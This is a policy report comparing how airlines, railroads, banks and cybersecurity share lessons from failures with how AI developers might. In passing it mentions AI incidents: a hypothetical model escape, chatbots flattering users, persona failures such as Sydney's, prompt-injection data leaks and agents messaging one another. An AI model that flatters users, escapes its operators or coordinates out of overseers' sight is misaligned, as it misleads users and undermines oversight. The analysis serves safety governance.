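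None of the milestones requires a company to tell the others about an incident. A company could meet every deadline, discover in February that its model had escaped through a fault that the other companies' systems share, and report it only to its own auditor and board.

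## Statistical studies of firms learning from other firms' failures

Unlike many failures at AI companies, airline crashes are hard to keep private. In industries with such visible accidents, researchers can count each firm's accidents over years and test whether they make other firms safer. Organisation researchers use the term "vicarious learning" for learning from another organisation's experience.

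Single cases are a poor guide to whether firms learn from each other, even in aviation. Haunschild and Sullivan's *Learning from Complexity* (2002) describes how British Airways advised changing the Concorde's water deflector in 1995. Air France did not make the change, as investigators learned after one of its Concordes crashed in 2000. No other airlines flew Concordes, so these two had strong reason to learn from each other. But Air France may have followed other advice from British Airways, and any crashes this prevented would not have been investigated.

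### How the studies measure learning

Studies of this kind usually start from an equation like this one, which researchers fit to the records of many firms over many years:

accident rate = baseline − (a × own past accidents) − (b × other firms' past accidents) + adjustments + chance

The accident rate is the number of accidents per unit of activity, such as 100,000 departures, so a large airline doesn't look dangerous just because it flies more. The number a is how much the rate drops for each accident the firm has had itself, and b is how much it drops for each accident at another firm. If firms learn from other firms' accidents, b should be greater than zero. The adjustments account for differences such as size, age and profits, and chance accounts for the remaining variation.

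These studies usually give older accidents less weight. Haunschild and Sullivan gave full weight to events from the previous year, two-thirds to those from the year before, one-third to those from the year before that, and none to anything older. An airline with three events last year, none the year before and three the year before that would score 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. Suppose that the other airlines' events add up to 30, that a is 0.1 and that b is 0.02. The airline's own events then lower its rate by 0.4, and the other airlines' events lower it by 0.6. The airline learns five times as much from each of its own events as from each of theirs, but it learns more in total from theirs. A claim that firms "learn more from others" could therefore refer to learning per event or to learning in total.

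Estimating b, the effect of other firms' accidents, is harder than estimating a, the effect of a firm's own. Other firms' accidents accumulate over the years while engines and regulations improve, and a simple model will attribute all the resulting safety gains to b. Researchers can remove such trends by comparing firms only within the same year. But in any one year, the number of accidents at other firms is the industry total minus the firm's own, so it varies between firms only because their own accidents vary, and the model already includes those. To measure b properly, researchers need firms that saw different failures at the same time.

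Banks provide that kind of variation because they operate in different local markets. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, studied whether other institutions' failures helped American commercial banks survive. They separated failures by place and by whether they involved banks or thrifts (savings institutions). Failures and near-failures in a bank's own area helped it survive more than those elsewhere, which a national trend can't easily explain. But a bank might also last longer because a rival's collapse left it with more customers, so the result is good evidence of learning only if the model accounts for that.

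### Railroads learned through outside agencies

The most direct evidence that firms learn from each other's failures comes from American freight railroads between 1975 and 2001. Dahlin and Baum (2025), in *My Accident or Yours*, found that the railroads learned more from other companies' accidents than from their own. They learned largely through outside agencies, which investigated accidents and recommended changes or wrote new rules. A railroad could become safer after a rival's crash by following the agencies' recommendations, without studying the crash itself.

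In the equation, b is positive whether a firm studied its rival's failure or obeyed a regulator, so it can't be used to tell the two apart. *No Firm Is an Island* describes the second case as a parallel process, in which industry-wide actors draw their own lessons from a serious failure and press individual firms to act. Estimates of vicarious learning that leave out these actors may count the effects of regulators' work as learning by firms.

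Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, measured the accident costs of the largest freight railroads over the same years. When a railroad's accident rate was far from the level it aspired to, it benefited more from other railroads' experience and less from its own. A company close to its target presumably has little reason to look beyond its own experience.

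### Varied causes taught airlines more

Haunschild and Sullivan's own study covers 310 American airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents between 1983 and 1997. They coded the causes of each event into 23 categories and measured how varied an airline's causes were:

variety = −(the sum, over all causes, of share × ln share)

An airline with four accidents from the same cause scores 0, and one whose four accidents all had different causes scores 1.39. The table shows the model's predictions for an airline, compared with an average of 4.07 events per 100,000 departures.

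| Difference in an airline's past | Predicted change in events per 100,000 departures |
| --- | --- |
| Ten more events of its own (weighted by age) | 0.4 fewer |
| More varied causes within each event, by one standard deviation | 0.9 fewer |
| More varied causes across its events, by one standard deviation | 1.7 fewer |

An executive described two accidents within a year at one airline. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane, and in the other, a maintenance crew forgot to replace the drive covers on the engines. The accidents seemed unrelated, but the airline eventually traced both to its emphasis on leaving on time. If ice had caused both accidents, the airline might only have made its rule about ice stricter.

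The estimates for variety are less certain than they appear because airlines with more events nearly always have more kinds of causes. The correlation between the two measures was 0.82. When the model included variety across events, the estimated effect of the number of events fell by about half and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

They also tested whether an airline that had made a particular kind of error later made fewer errors of that kind. It did so only in accidents that had a single cause. Overall rates could therefore fall while specific failures kept recurring.

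Haunschild and Sullivan's evidence that airlines learn from other airlines is indirect, because they measured the industry's experience in miles flown, not in accidents. Airlines with many aircraft types improved as those miles accumulated, whereas airlines with few types did not. Haunschild and Sullivan point out that this could reflect better technology or regulation as well as learning. Their estimate also depended heavily on the method, and was 2.6 times as large when they compared each airline only with itself over time.

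### Visible failures and fading lessons

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, asked how airlines could keep improving when accidents had become rare, at 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers. Airlines became safer after their own and other airlines' accidents, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016). After near misses, they improved only if the event showed obvious signs of major risk. Madsen worried that near misses that looked harmless "might be slipping through the cracks".

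*Failing to Learn* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) compared how past failures and past successes in the rocket industry affected whether an organisation's next launch would fail. Organisations learned more from failures, and how much they learned depended partly on the size of the failure. According to the university's summary, *Study shows failure better teacher than success* (2010), failures in this industry are "high profile and hard to conceal". Organisations therefore probably learn more from failed launches than from the less visible mistakes that make up most of a company's experience.

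Severe failures were not always followed by improvement. Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines with more severe past events generally had more events later, though the pattern reversed among airlines with few aircraft types. A severe accident may teach an airline something, but it may also be a sign that the airline has deeper problems.

Firms also forget what they learn from failures. The airline model worked best when it counted three years of events, with less weight on the older ones, and worse when it went back to 1983. Madsen and Desai found that rocket makers retained what they learned from failure for longer than what they learned from success, but not forever. After a wiring fault destroyed a Delta rocket in 1986, the launch industry inspected its existing boosters, ran tests, and developed new tools and procedures. Twelve years later, according to The Space Review, another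 rocket failed because of the same type of problem.

### Contrary results, and a flaw in the method

Drug development seems to show the opposite of learning from rivals' failures. *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development* reports that a biotech project was more likely to fail when other companies had had more related failures, and less likely to fail when they had had more related successes. Companies may have drawn the wrong lessons from their rivals. But all companies fail more often on diseases that are harder to treat, so the result doesn't show that rivals' failures made other companies' projects more likely to fail.

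A more serious challenge applies to many of the positive findings. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) created artificial data in which nobody learned anything, then analysed it with one of the standard methods. The results indicated strong learning from failure. They attribute this false result partly to a mechanical relationship between the variables.

For example, suppose an airline's risk never changes and it has five accidents in ten years, purely by chance. If four of them happen in the first five years, only one is left for the last five, whereas if one happens in the first five, four are left. In a model that compares each airline with its own ten-year average, more early accidents will therefore be associated with fewer later ones, which will look like learning.

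Bennett and Snyder list Haunschild and Sullivan's study, Baum and Dahlin's 2007 paper, and Madsen and Desai's study among those that used similar methods. Using improved methods, Bennett and Snyder found no direct evidence of learning from failure in liver transplants. The journal gave them its best paper award nine years later, and the committee wrote that the flaw in the earlier methods had shaped "an entire literature's conclusions" (*Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*, 2026).

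This makes the size of the estimates for airlines and railroads doubtful, and possibly their direction. It doesn't prove that they learned nothing, and liver transplants are very different from running trains. The flaw in the example exaggerates learning from a firm's own failures, which makes it more striking that Dahlin and Baum found railroads learning more from others' failures. But shared trends can exaggerate learning from others too, so even that comparison is uncertain.

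### Do the same conditions hold for AI developers?

In *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments*, Schulze, Barlow and Angus point out that the evidence for learning from failure comes from settings where failures are rare and their causes fairly clear. They consider it unclear when organisations learn from failures that are common and have ambiguous causes. Persona failures such as Sydney's are closer to this second kind, since outsiders still dispute their causes.

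The image leaks had a clear cause and a published remedy, much like the single-cause accidents that airlines did manage to reduce. Yet Microsoft, Google and Anthropic all repeated them. Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet write in *Opportunity, Motivation, and Ability to Learn from Failures and Errors* that learning depends on the three factors in the title. These companies had the opportunity and, for most products, the ability. Their motivation was probably weaker, since the leaks did them little public harm.

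The Sydney and Grok failures were as visible as a failed rocket launch. If AI developers behave like airlines, they will react to failures like these and neglect the ones that seem harmless. OpenAI's staff similarly neglected the seemingly harmless early signs of the Hugging Face breach.

Developers are also similar to one another, as banks in the same town are. They sell similar assistants trained on much of the same text, so each should be able to learn something about its own products from another's failure. But similar companies are likely to find the same fixes independently, which researchers using a statistical model could easily mistake for learning.

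An AI company might learn from varied failures, as the airline with the two accidents did, if it looks for what connects them. xAI gave a different cause for each of Grok's failures in February, May and July 2025, but each time text had reached the model without a proper check. Haunschild and Sullivan found no benefit from varied causes at the largest airlines, and suggested that people in one part of a complex organisation may not know what happens in another. Larger AI developers may have the same problem, which would fit the repeated leaks across Microsoft's and Google's products.

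How quickly lessons fade probably depends on what they are about. Airlines fly the same type of plane for many years, but AI companies replace models within months, so a lesson about one model's quirks may soon be out of date. Lessons about the software around the model last longer. For example, new products in 2026 still had the image leak of 2023.

Success can also mislead, because a faulty process sometimes produces a good result. Dahlin and her co-authors call such a result a spurious success, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *How can individuals, groups and organizations learn from failure* (2020). A developer that skips its long-conversation tests and launches without a scandal may conclude that the tests were unnecessary.

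### Why the numbers can't be carried over

An estimate from the airlines, such as 1.7 fewer events per 100,000 departures, can't be converted into a forecast for chatbots. Investigators count airline accidents and departures, but no one has a complete count of AI failures, and developers don't routinely publish the number of conversations or test runs in which a failure could have occurred.

Changes in how openly AI companies report failures would also distort any trend, because a company will appear to be getting worse when it starts publishing its failures and to be learning when it stops.

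The samples are also too different. Haunschild and Sullivan's main analysis used 1,781 observations, each covering one airline for one year. Nine AI developers observed for four years would give 36, and the developers changed their products, safeguards and disclosure habits during that time. With so few observations, a cluster of failures in one summer could determine the result.

Kim and Miner's research design would be easier to apply to AI developers than any study's estimates. Banks near a failure had more to learn from it than distant banks, and AI developers also differ in how exposed they are to a rival's failure. For example, after OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's flattery partly on users' ratings, researchers could have compared developers that trained on such ratings with developers that did not. If flattery had fallen mainly in the first group, that would have suggested those developers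 had learned from OpenAI, but the conclusion would have been tentative with only a few companies in each group.

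## How aviation and cybersecurity spread lessons, and how far AI resembles them

According to Dahlin and Baum, American railroads learned from each other's accidents largely through outside agencies. Aviation has a more complete set of such agencies, and one of the best known was created after a lesson from one airline failed to reach another.

### A near miss that stayed inside one airline

In October 1974 the pilots of an airliner heading for Dulles airport, near Washington, came down to 1,800 feet long before it was safe. A controller had cleared them for the approach, and the captain believed this let him descend at once to the last altitude on the chart. They landed without trouble, looked at the chart again and realised their mistake. Their airline had started an anonymous reporting programme that January, so they reported it.

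The airline took the report seriously, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates accidents. It contacted the control tower and reviewed the approach with several other pilots, who all read the chart correctly. It then decided it had nothing to recommend to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, and sent a reminder to its own crews. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies the airline as United.

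About six weeks later, on 1 December, TWA Flight 514 got the same clearance for the same runway. Its captain noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for that stretch, discussed it with his crew, and decided they could still descend to 1,800. The plane flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

TWA's pilots had no way of hearing about United's near miss. Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers did not report unsafe conditions to the FAA and the airlines because they feared punishment. The FAA was also at fault. Its own history of the crash, *Boeing 727-231*, repeats the NTSB's finding that the agency had known about the confusing terminology for several years and had not resolved it.

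### What the investigation changed

The NTSB made 14 recommendations. It cannot order anyone to follow them, but the FAA can, and the FAA told airlines to fit all their aircraft with a ground proximity warning system by December 1975. The system measures the aircraft's height by radio and gives a spoken warning if the ground is coming up too fast. The FAA says that this system and its successor helped cut the rate at which aircraft flew into the ground from one in 3 million flights to less than one in 20 million.

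United had reminded pilots to be careful, but the device worked even if a pilot had never heard of Flight 514. Blocking images from unknown websites protects chatbot users in a similar way.

Later versions of this alarm sometimes sounded when an aircraft was in no danger, and pilots were becoming desensitised to them, according to FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018). A programme that pools data from operators with 99 per cent of American airline traffic identified what set off the false alarms. A joint industry and government team then designed two remedies, and pilots reported fewer false alarms afterwards. AI developers have no comparable pool of data from everyday use, so each has to find out alone whether a safeguard annoys people so much that they ignore it.

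### Reporting without punishment

The FAA first tried to collect safety reports itself, in May 1975, which meant pilots had to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In April 1976 it handed the job to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since, and the FAA helps pay for it.

The protection has precise terms. The FAA may still find that a person broke a rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their certificate if four conditions hold:

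1. The violation was accidental.
2. It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified.
3. The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
4. The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

Two analysts read each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then removes everything that could identify the reporter and destroys the original. According to NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, the programme's director said that year that the programme had never broken anyone's confidentiality in a million reports.

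People evidently trust NASA's aviation safety reporting system. NASA received about 400 reports a month at the start and 8,841 a month in 2023, and the total has passed 2.3 million, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 246 reports.

Many alerts concern small problems. After a 2023 alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport promised to repaint, enlarge and move a painted X. But the reports also contributed to a 1981 rule that bans unnecessary talk and tasks in the cockpit during critical stages of a flight.

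NASA can't fix the hazards reported to ASRS, only pass the information to someone who can. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that it does not verify the reports, and according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20 per cent of them enter the public database. SKYbrary's encyclopedia entry, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, advises caution about statistics based on the number of reports. The same caution applies to the AI Incident Database's counts.

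The FAA now also runs its own voluntary reporting programmes, and a 2017 case shows what it gains by not punishing people who report. A crew landed on a taxiway at an airport without a control tower, reported it, and talked freely about what they had seen. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, so the crew could see only the taxiway's. If the pilots had kept quiet, the next crew might have made the same mistake.

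### What the industry's safety team can claim

The FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which dealt with the false alarms, in 1997. According to GAO, two commissions called that year for an 80 per cent cut in the accident rate by 2007. The team looks for risks in the pooled data and designs remedies, which airlines adopt voluntarily. FAA inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks the team identified, and may watch an airline more closely if it has not. The Frontier Model Forum's members also share information voluntarily, but no inspector checks what they do with it.

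The FAA says the risk of dying on a commercial flight in the United States fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. An FAA article in a publication from NHTSA (2016), the American road-safety regulator, credits the team for the drop. The FAA's more careful 2018 account credits the team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

The commissions had asked for fewer accidents, while the 83 per cent refers to "fatality risk". The team counts a crash that kills everyone on board as 1, and a crash that kills a quarter of them as 0.25. On this measure, the 65 serious accidents at American airlines from 2000 to 2022 total only 13.9, according to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023). With totals this small, one or two crashes can change the percentage a lot.

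Flying in the United States clearly became much safer, but the 83 per cent figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from sharing lessons. The statistical studies of airlines have the same limitation.

### Four weeks from one flight to a worldwide order

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched down without a command from its pilots. The autopilot stayed on, the aircraft lost a little altitude, and the rest of the flight was uneventful. Airbus suspected a computer that helps move the control surfaces. EASA (2026) explains that a software update had made the computer vulnerable, and Airbus (2025) warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt its data.

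Airbus alerted operators on 28 November, 29 days after the flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency order the same day, and the FAA sent its own version to every known American owner. Operators had to replace or modify the computer on each affected aircraft before its next flight, except that they could fly it without passengers, up to three times, to reach a place where mechanics could do the work.

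Early press reports, including ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025), put the number of affected aircraft at about 6,000 worldwide. On newer aircraft, the fix was to undo the recent update, which took a few hours at most. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of the 2,007 aircraft on the American register might need it, at three hours' labour, or $255, each.

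The regulators acted before they were sure of the cause. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July 2026, still calls the computer a "possible contributing factor". It clarifies which computers operators must remove by listing their part numbers, so an inspector can check an aircraft by reading a label.

OpenAI also undid a faulty update that year, after ChatGPT began flattering its users. Because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, it could restore the earlier version for everyone in about 24 hours, without needing an order or mechanics. AI developers that work this way can get a fix to their own users faster than Airbus can. A developer is in a worse position than Airbus if it lets customers download its models, because it may not know who has a copy.

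Aviation orders do less to spread lessons between rival manufacturers. JetBlue's competitors received the lesson because they fly the same aircraft. AI developers build different models, so the nearest equivalent of a rival developer is Boeing, and an order about an Airbus computer does not require Boeing to do anything. EASA only invites people to report similar faults in products that the order does not cover. In AI, the warnings that Irregular sent to its customers in July 2026 came closest to the A320 order, because those developers had all used the same faulty tests.

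### The two 737 MAX crashes

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor, according to FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*. On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew in Indonesia struggled with the controls, adjusted them by hand, landed safely in Jakarta and reported the problems. Mechanics serviced and tested the aircraft, according to a memo for the US House of Representatives (2019), and the airline put it back into service. The aircraft crashed the next day with 189 people on board.

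The FAA issued an emergency order nine days later, with instructions for operators and crews. According to FlyerTalk's summary of the government inspector general's findings, the order did not mention MCAS. Pilots at other airlines therefore learned what might go wrong and how to respond, but not the cause.

The FAA did not fully understand the cause either. Its engineers began asking Boeing detailed questions about MCAS only in January 2019, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. Boeing had changed the software during development without sending the agency certification documents that described the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but important certification engineers did not, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*.

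The FAA's report on MCAS was still in management review on 10 March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people, 132 days after the first crash. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later. Working with Boeing, foreign regulators and independent panels, it then identified seven safety issues that had contributed to the crashes, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020). It lifted the grounding in November 2020.

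Aviation already had accident investigators, a regulator with binding powers and more than 40 years of confidential reporting. The order reached operators quickly, but it left out the most important fact. Similarly, in the earlier invented example, Alder told Birch about its ten-exchange limit without explaining the reason for it. The split inside the FAA resembles the one at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach.

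An AI regulator that could order fixes would depend just as heavily on what developers told it. It might do worse, because Boeing's engineers could have explained what MCAS did, while AI developers often can't explain why a model behaved as it did.

### How a software flaw travels

Cybersecurity relies much less on regulators. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the program's makers first and the public later, a routine called coordinated disclosure. For example, a researcher might find that a specially made PDF can take over a computer through a free program that Alder and Birch both use to open PDFs customers send to their chatbots.

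1. On 1 March she tells the program's authors privately. She gives them 90 days, a common limit, after which she will publish whatever they have done.
2. The authors confirm the flaw and get a number for it from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw by the same name.
3. On 10 April they release a corrected version of the program, the patch, and publish the number with a short description.
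4. That night, software at Alder and at Birch compares the programs each company has installed with the catalogue, and flags the old version. Both companies install the patch in the morning.

Birch has now avoided a failure without having to experience it first, and without anyone there reading a post-mortem or understanding the flaw. The weak point is the last step, because attackers can read the catalogue too and will look for companies that have not installed the patch.

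Google's quick fix to NotebookLM after Rehberger published his report suggests that the deadline gives researchers leverage over slow companies. But a company that dismisses the problem, as xAI did with Grok's leak, can let the deadline pass without fixing it.

EchoLeak, the 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, went through this routine and received a CVE number. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so its customers were protected without doing anything. Google could not install that fix because its assistants run on different code. Its engineers would have had to read the description, recognise the pattern and search their own products for it. The security industry also keeps a catalogue of general types of weakness, which is closer to what rival AI developers need than a list of flaws in particular products.

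Banks, hospitals and power companies also share warnings through industry information sharing and analysis centres. If thieves email one bank's staff an invoice containing malware, the bank can pass the sender's address and the file's digital fingerprint to the others, whose filters can then block both. Sharing makes sense even among competitors, since the same thieves will probably target other banks.

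The Frontier Model Forum's exchange of jailbreaks follows the same logic, and probably works for the same reason. The exchange is much less useful when a company causes its own failure. No filter at Google could have caught the old instructions that xAI's code reactivated, or OpenAI's decision to train on users' ratings.

### AI beside the two industries

The table compares the conditions that help lessons travel in each field.

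| Condition | Aviation | Cybersecurity | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known cause | Usually, once investigators finish | Usually, because engineers can read the faulty code | Often for the software around a model; disputed for persona failures |
| Fix that works on another firm's product | Yes, for airlines with the same aircraft; some devices suit any aircraft | Yes, for companies that use the same program | Seldom for a model; safer designs and tests can carry over |
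| Independent investigator | Government agencies such as the NTSB | Mostly outside researchers | Evaluators whom the developer invites |
| Protection for reporters | FAA waiver for people who report to NASA | Depends on the company and the law | Mostly proposals |
| Power to compel | Orders that can keep aircraft on the ground | Mostly the threat of publication | Some reporting duties and voluntary accords |
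| Competitors' incentives | Airlines share aircraft, inspectors and nervous passengers | Companies face the same attackers | A rival's failure may bring in customers, and its warning may create liability |

AI most resembles aviation and cybersecurity when a failure comes from ordinary software or a shared supplier. Even then, as the image leaks showed, knowing the cause and the remedy may not be enough when nobody can force a company to act.

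The investigators differ more. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research and limited what they could examine, while the NTSB does not need an invitation. The NTSB is also separate from the regulator, the FAA, so it could blame the FAA in its report on Flight 514. It can also make recommendations before it finishes an investigation. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, it issued urgent recommendations in March, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately, according to NTSB (2026). The full investigation ended about a year after the collision.

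Thorough investigations of AI incidents would also be slow, but investigators could follow the NTSB's practice and warn all developers about an urgent hazard before explaining its cause. It would make sense to give the independent agency that CSET recommends the power to issue such warnings.

Aviation does not always publish the lessons of its accidents. Authorities released final reports on only about 58 per cent of the airline accidents between 2020 and 2024, and on about 41 per cent of the fatal ones, according to Airways, which cites the Flight Safety Foundation. Some of the remaining investigations may still be under way, but airlines elsewhere can't learn much from them until the reports are published.

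### A model has no patch that others can install

The obvious objection to copying either industry is that a chatbot's behaviour comes from a training process that differs between companies, so it has no replaceable part. An order modelled on the A320's could not specify a part to replace to stop chatbots flattering users. xAI could delete the revived instructions from Grok's input, but other companies did not have those instructions. Lu and colleagues kept three models in character by limiting their internal activity, but they had to measure each model separately to find its limits.

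The objection is strong against any plan that treats a persona failure like a flaw in a PDF reader. It is a weaker reason to ignore aviation, where many remedies did not involve replacing parts. After Flight 514, the FAA changed what controllers say to pilots, and chart makers changed the format of their charts. Those changes worked at airlines with very different aircraft because they addressed communication failures between people and machines.

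AI developers have similar lessons to share about how they work. Whatever model it builds, any company can test for flattery before launch, treat its testers' doubts as a reason to delay, record the full text that reaches the model, or block internet access during a hacking test. A corrected program usually guarantees the result, but these practices don't, so each developer has to check that they worked on its own system.

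It is harder to check that a problem has been fixed in an AI model than in an aircraft. An inspector can confirm in a minute that a mechanic has removed an affected computer from an A320. Confirming that a model no longer flatters people would take hundreds of conversations, a definition of flattery and a threshold for how much is acceptable, and the developer's next update could make the result out of date. Regulators could still require such a test, as they require crash tests for cars, but they would be requiring developers to measure a problem, not to install a known fix.

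### What AI could borrow

Some people have tried to bring these approaches to AI. The AI Incident Database was modeled on aviation's databases, but without the specialist investigations behind them. It also invited companies to submit their own accounts, which Richards and colleagues note followed a practice in cybersecurity, but almost none did. The editors also planned to have experts suggest likely technical causes, but no entry had any by March 2025.

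Both attempts copied the database but not the incentive to report to it. Pilots report to NASA because the FAA gives them something in return, while a developer that explains its failure to the AI Incident Database gets only more publicity for that failure. The Frontier Model Forum also looks to aviation, and recognises that fear of penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage quickly makes sharing less valuable.

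A closer copy of NASA's system would protect the individuals who report problems instead of companies. Someone at OpenAI who saw the agents' messages in late May 2026 could have described them to a neutral body, which could have asked other developers whether their agents did the same. NASA (2021) has presented its model for use in other fields, including cybersecurity.

The terms would need to change, though. The FAA's waiver covers accidental violations, whereas OpenAI launched the flattering model deliberately and broke no rule. A person who reported such a decision would need protection from their employer more than from a regulator. Anonymity would also be harder to provide. Thousands of pilots could have written almost any report that NASA receives, but perhaps a few dozen people in the world could have described that swarm of agents. The neutral body might have to wait until it had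 similar reports from several companies, or publish only the general type of failure, so other developers would learn about the failure later or in less detail.

AI could borrow cybersecurity's practice of giving each known flaw a public number. The AI Incident Database numbers individual events, so Sydney and Grok have separate entries. A single number for chatbots that copy their users' tone could cover both, and its entry could list the known causes and a test that any developer could run. xAI could then have stated in Grok 4's model card that it had tested for this flaw, and outsiders could have asked every other developer whether they had done the same.

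Agreeing on the test would be the difficult part. xAI's flattery test for Grok 4, for example, did not cover the behaviour that had gone wrong in ChatGPT. Under a loose definition, xAI could have claimed to have dealt with the numbered failure without testing for it.
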